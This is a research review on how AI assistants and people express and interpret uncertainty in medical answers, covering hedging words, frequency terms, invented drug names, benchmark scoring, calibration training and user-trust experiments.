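Readers may also be unable to tell which number a hedge applies to. "I'm not sure, but adults can take 1,000 mg every six hours, up to 3,000 mg a day" has one hedge and three numbers. For 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, British and US labels give the same single dose but different intervals and daily limits, so the hedge should apply only to those last two numbers. "You can take 1,000 mg at once, but the interval and daily limit depend on the country" is no longer and shows the reader what to check.

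### Turning a known probability into a word

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only how models turn numbers into words. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated predictions of a single risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. For each list, a model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

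The lists came from 100 distributions, which combined ten levels of risk with ten levels of certainty. The researchers presented the lists in six scenarios, including floods, gambling and the chance that a patient given a drug for severe pain would go into anaphylactic shock. They gave each model every case ten times at each of ten output randomness settings.

Consistency is the share of pairs among the ten repetitions in which the model chose the same phrase both times. A model that wrote "likely" eight times and "very likely" twice would have 29 matching pairs out of 45, a consistency of 0.64.

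The calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. It is based on how often the stronger phrase goes with the higher value in comparisons between cases with different phrases, and it is lower if the model left some phrases unused. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense, because a model could call a 15% risk "likely" and still keep its phrases in the right order.

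A model can be consistent but poorly calibrated. On the likelihood phrases, a small DeepSeek model, R1-7B, scored 0.96 for consistency but 0.18 for calibration. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, scored 1.00 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration. Its choices differed from published reference ranges by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the risk. The anaphylaxis setting was not systematically easier or harder than the others.

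The models did much worse with phrases for certainty. No model scored above 0.40 for calibration, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 despite perfect consistency. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the spread of the predictions.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test with summary statistics in the prompt to find out whether the models had simply failed to summarise 100 numbers. The statistics were the most likely value and a "sample size", which is larger when the predictions lie closer together. Calibration did not improve for any model and got slightly worse for several small ones. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in matching a known number to a word.

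That conclusion is convincing for the likelihood phrases, but the test of certainty was less fair. A sample size of 450 has no obvious place between "completely uncertain" and "completely certain", and a model saw only one case at a time, so it couldn't compare that case with others. Even the widest distribution had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" arguably fitted none of the cases. Yet the score penalises unused phrases so heavily that a model that used only two of the seven could get at most 0.36, however well it ordered them. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its result for likelihood.

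### What "common" and "rare" mean on a leaflet

Readers of medicine leaflets have the same problem. The European Commission gives the frequency words for side effects fixed meanings, so "common" means a risk of 1% to 10%. The table compares these definitions with lay readers' average estimates and four chatbots' answers, all in percentages, as reported in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025).

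| Word | Official definition | Lay readers' average | Four chatbots, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1 | 10.0 | 1.6–6.0 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1 | 17.6 | 9.5–15.0 |
| Common | 1–10 | 58.7 | 16.5–65.5 |
| Very common | 10 or more | 60.1 | 41.8–80.0 |
| Possible | none | 43.3 | 13.8–55.5 |
| Likely | none | 71.9 | 66.8–74.2 |
| Usual | none | 75.4 | 15.1–52.5 |
| Very likely | none | 84.3 | 77.0–90.0 |

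On average, lay readers put "rare" at 10%, at least a hundred times the official figure, and "common" at almost six times the top of its range. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, individual estimates ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so one reader's "rare" can be more frequent than another's "common". In two large studies of the official labels, with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of the estimates fell outside the official range.

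Some of this could come from people's general difficulty with percentages, but comparisons between words and numbers suggest that the words cause much of it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. A meta-analysis, *Words or numbers?*, found similar gaps across ten studies, of about 35 percentage points for "common" and 10 for "rare". Even among people who saw numbers, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability.

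People also depart from the official scale when they choose the word themselves. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients matched five official labels to frequencies. For a side effect that occurs in 1 of 200 people (0.5%), 45% chose "common" and 29% chose the official label, "uncommon". But people who read the word "common" imagine a risk of 59% on average. The two findings come from different groups and tasks, but they suggest that writers can't find the right word just by asking what sounds natural.

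Misreading a frequency word may not make patients expect to have the side effect themselves. A survey in England, *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, found that readers' estimates of the frequencies these words describe had little if any influence on whether they expected to have side effects.

### How chatbots read the same words

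An assistant that explains a leaflet has to interpret words such as "rare". In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what probability ten such words meant. When the models could answer freely, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. Anxious wording in the question made the odds of a reply without a number 4.6 times as high, and a severe condition made them about three times as high. A worried patient would therefore be less likely to learn that a "rare" side effect affects at most one person in a thousand.

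The figures in the table come from a second experiment, in which the models had to give a number. All four models were close to lay readers on "likely" and "very likely". Their figures for "common" ranged from 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 65.5% for Gemini 2.0, all above the official limit of 10%. The researchers concluded that the models are closer to lay interpretations than to the official ones. That is true of the averages for "uncommon" and "common", but Claude's and Grok's figures for "common" were closer to the official limit than to the lay average. The chatbots' average for "rare" was 4.2%, which in percentage points is slightly closer to the official limit of 0.1% than to the lay figure of 10%. As a ratio, it is closer to the lay figure, since it is about 40 times the official limit and a little less than half the lay figure.

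All four models are now old, and later, larger comparisons have covered many more phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people score hedged answers to general-knowledge questions from 0 to 100 for confidence. GPT-5's scores for the same answers differed from the average human score by roughly 13.5 points, while a small model trained on human scores was off by about 7. The researchers kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 human scores, discarding those far from the mean, so people disagreed more than the remaining scores suggest. An individual reader may well be further from the average than GPT-5 was.

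The researchers also checked whether hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5-mini's AUROC was 0.76 with an ordinary prompt and 0.81 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure (0.5 is no better than guessing). On an easier set, the same instruction raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.60, which would still be little help to a user deciding which answers to check.

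*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports human ratings of how much uncertainty 115 phrases convey, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The researchers found that models often use words such as "possible" for answers that are much less uncertain than people would assume. Still, on medical exam questions, the human ratings separated DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as two standard measures of internal confidence. For GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than guessing.

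Duan and colleagues then built a separate dictionary for each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used a phrase. If answers marked "possible" are right 80% of the time, "possible" counts as roughly 80% for that model. An app could use such a dictionary to decide when to show a warning, but a patient can't use one because the same word would mean different things from different assistants.

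### Confident answers about drugs that don't exist

A hedge can inform or mislead readers only if the model writes one. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on invented drug names with realistic endings, such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of a real family of antibiotics. They asked, for example, whether the drug was effective for a certain condition, and a language model judged whether each reply treated the drug as real.

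The table shows, for three of the models, what percentage of the replies that accepted a drug as real also expressed doubt. Any expression of doubt counted, including the word "may", a suggestion that the name was misspelled, or a request for clarification.

| Model | Invented drugs | Real drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Meditron3-7B (medical) | 33.6 | 41.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 27.1 | 28.3 |

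Between 66% and 98% of the replies that accepted an invented drug as real expressed no uncertainty. All three models hedged slightly more often about real drugs than about invented ones, so a reader couldn't have used the hedges to tell which drugs were invented.

These percentages leave out replies in which the model recognised that the drug didn't exist, which is also a way of expressing doubt. The 98% for Gemini 3 Flash therefore doesn't mean that it was confidently wrong about 98% of the invented drugs. Two of the three models are also small, and Meditron3 tended to accept almost any name. The questions were about treatment, not doses, but a user who misspells a drug's name could have the same problem when asking how much to take.

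Mo and colleagues examined 70 replies that treated a fake drug as real, and 79% contained information that belonged to a real drug. A useful hedge would have shown the reader where that information came from, for example "I don't know this drug, but its name looks like a penicillin". The models rarely did this. In a multiple-choice version with 70 invented names, Qwen2.5-7B chose the definition that matched the name's ending 41 times but mentioned the ending in only eight of its explanations.

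### How HealthBench scores an uncertain answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the best-known benchmark that gives credit for hedging in health answers. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model's score is:

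score = points earned ÷ sum of all the positive points available, with negative results raised to 0

In one example, a user demands a final answer about what is causing a headache and refuses to give any more information. A reply earns 5 points for hedging appropriately and another 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. A reply that meets only one of these two criteria gets 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5.

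Criteria can also penalise overconfidence. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a paper on training models with lists of this kind, describes a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply loses 10 points for calling the tea as effective as other antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea may support mood but isn't enough as a treatment, and 7 for discussing the trial evidence without overstating it. Under HealthBench's formula, using these three criteria alone, a reply that met both positive criteria and avoided the false claim would score 15 ÷ 15 = 1. Adding the false claim would lower the score to 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33, and a reply that made only the false claim would score 0.

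Physicians also labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which the assistant could clear up by asking the user a question. Uncertainty is irreducible when the medical evidence itself doesn't settle the matter. If the answer to a dosing question depends on when the user took the last dose, the assistant should ask, whereas weak evidence calls for a hedge.

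In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined how often physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 19.2% of those on hedging, the lowest rate of any theme. They seem to find it harder to agree on a good answer when the user has left something out (reducible uncertainty) than when the science is unsettled (irreducible uncertainty). The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none, while irreducible uncertainty made no difference. But even reducible uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

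A criterion for "appropriate hedging" is either met or not, so a model gets the same credit for "possibly" as for "probably". Such criteria can show whether a model hedged where physicians wanted a hedge, but not whether the word it used matched its chance of being right.

### Training a model to match its hedges to its confidence

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trains a model to choose hedges that fit its internal confidence. It needs no answer key, because the training examples come from the model's own replies. For each question, the researchers:

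1. sample ten answers from the model;
2. measure the confidence in each answer as the share of the other nine that don't contradict it;
3. look up a matching hedge in a table based on how people interpret such words, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%;
4. rewrite the answer with that hedge, and train the model on the result.

Suppose seven of ten answers give a daily limit of eight tablets and three give six. Each answer of eight agrees with six of the other nine (67%), so it becomes "It is likely that the limit is eight." Each answer of six agrees with two of the other nine (22%), so it becomes "It is unlikely that the limit is six." The model learns from all ten, so it should still give each limit about as often as before, but with a hedge.

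The researchers scored the match between hedges and internal confidence from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. On general-knowledge questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training, it scored 0.78 on those questions and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets.

The trained model was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the untrained model under an ordinary prompt, and 3.0 to 6.6 points less accurate than the untrained model under a prompt that asked for uncertainty. Some of the larger gap may come from the marking, which accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so a reply that named several possibilities was more likely to be marked correct.

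Faithful hedges can also be hard to use. When the trained model was asked who directed a film called *Two of Us*, it named a man and added that he was unlikely to have directed it. On the question set where it was right only 22% of the time, it described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its replies. Such wording might match the model's confidence, but a patient who reads "It is unlikely that the limit is 3,000 mg" will take it as a denial and may conclude that the limit is something else. It would be clearer to say "I don't know the limit".

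FUT also doesn't correct confident errors, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that gives the same wrong dose all ten times learns to present it as certain. The experiments used short factual questions and models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work for a long answer with several doses.

### Words or percentages

In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority of patients preferred numbers, alone or together with words. But adding a word to a number may not be harmless. According to its title, one trial in their review, by Knapp, Gardner and Woolf, found that combining the two increased people's perceived risk of side effects.

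The case for using numbers is strong when describing a risk in the world. A leaflet or an assistant that has the figure can give "up to 1 in 1,000 people" instead of "rare", and readers will estimate the risk more accurately, even if many still get it wrong.

The case for numbers over words is weaker when an assistant is expressing doubt about its own answer. The preference studies asked about side effects, diseases and treatments, not about statements like "70% sure that the limit is 3,000 mg". A percentage saves readers from guessing what "probably" means, but it can't correct a model whose confidence is wrong, and assistants' self-rated percentages cluster near the top of the scale. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version of OLMo 2 to predict its confidence as a number, and it matched internal confidence only slightly better than the version that used words, at 0.81 against 0.78.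 With either words or numbers, a model first has to learn to match what it states to its internal confidence.

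## How people judge answers that carry no hedge

Many answers contain no words of doubt. Someone who reads "The daily limit is 4,000 mg", followed by a paragraph of explanation, has to judge the answer by other features, such as how smoothly it reads, how long and detailed it is, and how exact the figure looks. Experiments suggest that these features affect how much people believe an answer but are poor guides to whether it is right.

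### What the model knows and what the reader can tell

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their answers. Each of the 301 US participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured internal confidence from answer probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and by having the model grade its own answer for the trivia.

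In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations that the models wrote without instructions about confidence. In one explanation, GPT-3.5 opened with its answer, explained what happens when two carts collide and stick together, and repeated that the answer was correct.

The researchers looked for two gaps between models and readers:

- calibration gap = the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) minus the model's
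- discrimination gap = the model's AUROC minus the readers'

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations matched the models' internal confidence.

| Measure | Model answering | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
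| ECE | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE | GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC | GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers who saw the default explanations told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Most of the information in those probabilities about which answers were wrong never reached the readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

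The calibration gap varied more across models. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers believed the answers too readily, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had the largest discrimination gap, at 0.19. Its readers had a fairly good idea of how often it was right but could hardly tell which answers were right.

The choice of questions may have made some readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. A reader who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have been too trusting on the selected questions and slightly too sceptical on the full set. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about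 equally well on both.

These models are old, and the questions were general. If a newer assistant makes fewer mistakes, readers' confidence in it might be justified on average, but readers could still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, another 179 participants read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some answers gave no explanation and had a median length of nine words. Others added a short explanation, with a median of 24 to 34 words depending on the model, or a long one, with a median of 64 to 115.

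Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues believed answers with long explanations more than those with short explanations, and believed those with no explanation least. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence.

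Long explanations didn't help readers find the errors. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference. Both AUROCs are close to the level expected from guessing, partly because the researchers assigned the opening phrases without regard to whether the answer was right.

Long explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of detail. Either way, readers found the reasons persuasive even when they supported a wrong answer. An assistant that gives a wrong daily limit for a drug and adds three correct sentences about how the liver processes it may therefore be more convincing than one that gives only the number. This is an inference, since the experiment included no doses.

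Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write convincing explanations for doubtful answers, though they tested neither. First, companies train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Second, a model generates text in order, so once it has written an answer, it may continue with whatever best supports that answer.

### Doubt without a better answer

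Readers were most confident when the answer opened with "I am sure" and least confident when it opened with "I am not sure", so the researchers simulated what would happen if the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings where its confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ratings where it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ratings where it was higher. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows.

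The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an average AUROC of 0.649 across all the cut-offs tried, compared with 0.694 for the best cut-offs and 0.589 for the default wording. A further experiment with 81 people and more varied wording gave similar improvements, so the effect doesn't depend on one set of stock phrases.

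However, readers' own answers didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them.

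Outside the experiment, someone who doubts a dose can read the packet or ask a pharmacist. The participants had only the model's answer and their own knowledge, so the experiment left out the main way doubt could prevent harm.

### Answers from doctors and from GPT-3

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then recruited 300 people for three experiments. Each participant read ten questions, each with a reply from a doctor or GPT-3.

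In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, the rate expected by chance, but their average confidence was nearly 4 out of 5.

The second experiment left the source unstated and asked 96 people to rate the answers, with the following averages:

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
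| Considered valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

People were almost as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the high-accuracy ones. The differences in willingness could be due to chance (p = 0.094), so the data don't show that people preferred to follow inaccurate AI advice over doctors' advice. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the study, hints at such a preference when it describes people's reaction to the low-accuracy answers as comparable with, "if not stronger than", their reaction to the doctors' answers.

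An answer could fall into the "low accuracy" group even if one physician called it accurate and three called it "maybe" accurate, so the label didn't always mean the answer was wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a separate comparison, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know it rated the two about equally. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than their ratings indicated.

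Fluency might explain the preference for AI. Length can't, because the three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. One doctor's reply about taping fingers ran several instructions together and misspelled "circulation", while GPT-3 answered in tidy sentences. Scores on a standard readability formula didn't differ reliably, but such formulas are based on word and sentence length and don't account for typing errors or missing words.

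Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors on such forums tend to be volunteers and probably try to be useful rather than thorough. Doctors giving their best answers might have scored higher. This weakens the comparison between AI and doctors, but it doesn't affect the comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, which matters more to someone reading an assistant's reply.

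The study also mixes hedged and unhedged answers. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no, while GPT-3 said it might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Since the researchers didn't control the wording, the ratings can't show how much of the trust came from confident phrasing. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is far behind current models.

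### Where a conversation loses information

Asking follow-up questions might help people judge an assistant's answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten patient descriptions, then chose among five options from self-care to an ambulance and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some could talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ as much as they liked. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the NHS's.

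When the models alone received the full description, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show that much information was lost between users and models, in both directions. Users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full description.

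An even larger share was lost between the model's reply and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were relevant. If users had been good at recognising the better suggestions, a much higher percentage of the conditions they listed would have been relevant. This resembles the discrimination gap, although Bean and colleagues measured what people chose, not how likely they thought each suggestion was to be right.

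Two users seemed to rely on the model as they might on a person. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The other held back some symptoms to see whether the model's suggestions would fit them, which is a more useful way to check an answer than judging its tone.

Standard tests would not have revealed these problems. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly about the matching patient. When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

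The conversations date from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. According to Riddle, OpenAI said that an earlier study, apparently this one, had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

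None of the tasks asked for a dose, but a conversation about dosing could lose information at the same two points. A user might forget to mention a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, or might read a reply that gives a single dose, an interval and a daily limit and remember the wrong number.

### Exact figures as a sign of confidence

People can also infer confidence from the precision of an unhedged number. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, participants read other people's numerical answers and judged those who gave exact figures ("2,611 miles") to be more confident than those who gave round ones ("2,600 miles"). In the other, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items using suggestions such as "$60" or "$63", then chose which of the people suggesting prices would advise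 them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise estimates.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* calls this preference clear, though it may not be large. The article also suggests that precision may affect which doctor people trust about a drug's risks, but neither experiment tested this.

The precision of a person's estimate is some evidence of its accuracy, since someone who says "2,611 miles" has often looked it up. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the number of figures predicted accuracy even after accounting for people's own confidence ratings.

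Precision is a less reliable cue when a number comes from a language model, because a calculation can produce many digits whether or not its inputs are right. Zhong and colleagues' system gave a wrong dexamethasone dose to two decimal places, 4.89 mg.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing people when they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. People who distrust a chatbot may therefore pay little attention to how precise its numbers are. Two experiments in *Context precision and social perception* found that people form different impressions of a speaker who says "forty-nine", "fifty" or "around fifty" minutes, and that these impressions depend on the situation.

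Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, ran five studies of AI in marketing, in which an AI gave consumers either precise or imprecise information. Precise information led to more favourable evaluations and stronger intentions to act, apparently by increasing trust. The effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was, so precise figures may not help when people know the assistant is wrong.

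Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, showed 227 people an AI's advice on wearing masks or securing an online account. The precise version used structured, impersonal wording, such as a numbered list of steps for securing the account, and it had only a limited effect on trust in the AI's competence. This student thesis suggests that an orderly layout may not be enough to make advice seem competent, but it examined precise style rather than exact numbers.

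### "487 mg" and "about 500 mg"

Apparently no published experiment has varied the precision of a dose, so any application to drugs is an inference. Results from price guessing and marketing suggest that many readers will find an assistant that says "487 mg" more confident than one that says "about 500 mg", as if it had calculated the dose for them personally. But "about" is also a hedge, so the two answers differ in more than rounding. A fair test would compare "487 mg" with a plain "500 mg".

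Even then, the effect might not carry over to doses, because correct doses are often round. Manufacturers make tablets in strengths such as 500 mg, so the round figure on a packet is exact. Someone with those tablets can't practically take 487 mg and may find the number odd. Zhang and Schwarz argue that a precise number is appropriate only when the precision is justified and useful for the task. Uneven figures would look more natural for a liquid medicine or a kidney-function result, so readers might be more likely to see them there as a sign of careful work.

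Rounding may help people remember a number. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, people who read round numbers later came closer to the true values than people who read the precise ones. That could be useful to someone who reads a dose in the morning and takes it in the evening. But rounding can move a result across a threshold. If an assistant rounded the 80-year-old woman's creatinine clearance from 29.5 to 30, she would no longer appear to need the lower dose.

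An assistant could also keep the exact figure and add a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether adding a range makes people less willing to follow numerical advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only the best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game. Others also read that the total had a 75% chance of being between 30 and 60.

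Most of the studies measured how often people chose the adviser's forecast over their own. Two used a weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (adviser's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first predicts 55 points, sees a forecast of 45 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of 0.5, halfway between ignoring it and adopting it. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more when it came with a range, although not every difference was statistically significant.

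At least for forecasts, where people expect some uncertainty, developers therefore need not worry that users will ignore a number just because it comes with a range. This may not hold for doses. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range can persuade people by showing them that their own estimate falls outside it, but someone who asks an assistant how much of a drug to take often has no estimate of their own.

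## What hedges and disclaimers change in users' decisions

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can prevent harm by leading people to check or reject a wrong answer, but it can also cause harm by leading them to reject a right one. A limited search found no experiment that varied the wording around an actual dose, drug interaction or cut-off and recorded what people decided. The closest evidence comes from studies of other medical questions and, in some cases, of puzzles and trivia.

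### An assistant that was right half the time

In *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer from memory. They could use any source, including a search engine. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional assistant. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

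One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge instead, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no assistant. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

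| Group | Same answer as the assistant (%) | Correct answers (%) | Confidence in the assistant's answer (1–5) | Willingness to use the assistant (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9 | 63.9 | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4 | 74.2 | – | – |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered users' agreement with the assistant by 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's unclear", had weaker effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't prove that first-person hedges work better. The groups did differ in their willingness to use the assistant again, which only the first-person hedges reduced.

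People without the assistant did best, and 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of the group that got plain answers. An assistant that is wrong half the time is worse than a search engine, so almost anything that made people trust it less would have improved their results. Today's assistants are right far more often on most medical questions, so the same loss of trust could do more harm than good.

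### Separate results for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also analysed the questions the assistant got right separately from those it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of participants' answers that were correct.

| What participants saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Plain answers only | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
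| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

Two-thirds of the people who saw a wrong answer without a hedge followed it. With a first-person hedge, 48% still did, so hedges reduced overreliance but left much of it. They also caused some underreliance. In the impersonal group, hedged answers made people 15 points more accurate when the assistant was wrong and 12 points less accurate when it was right. In the first-person group, accuracy rose 8 points when the assistant was wrong and fell 3 points when it was right. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and each figure is based on few questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

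The first-person group was also more accurate on questions where the assistant's answer had no hedge. It got 73.6% of those questions right and 75.7% of the ones with hedged answers, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw only plain answers. Seeing a few hedges may have made people warier of everything the assistant told them, or this group may have contained more careful people. If growing wariness is the explanation, someone who asks a single question about a dose would benefit less than the participants did.

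Hedges also led some people to check other sources. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet when the answer had a hedge and 23% when it didn't. Checking another source is the most useful reaction to a doubtful dose, since the packet or a pharmacist can usually provide the correct one.

When the researchers asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the hedged groups said it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or to seem thoughtful. A user who thinks "I'm not sure" is legal caution has little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

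### A survey that found little effect of tone

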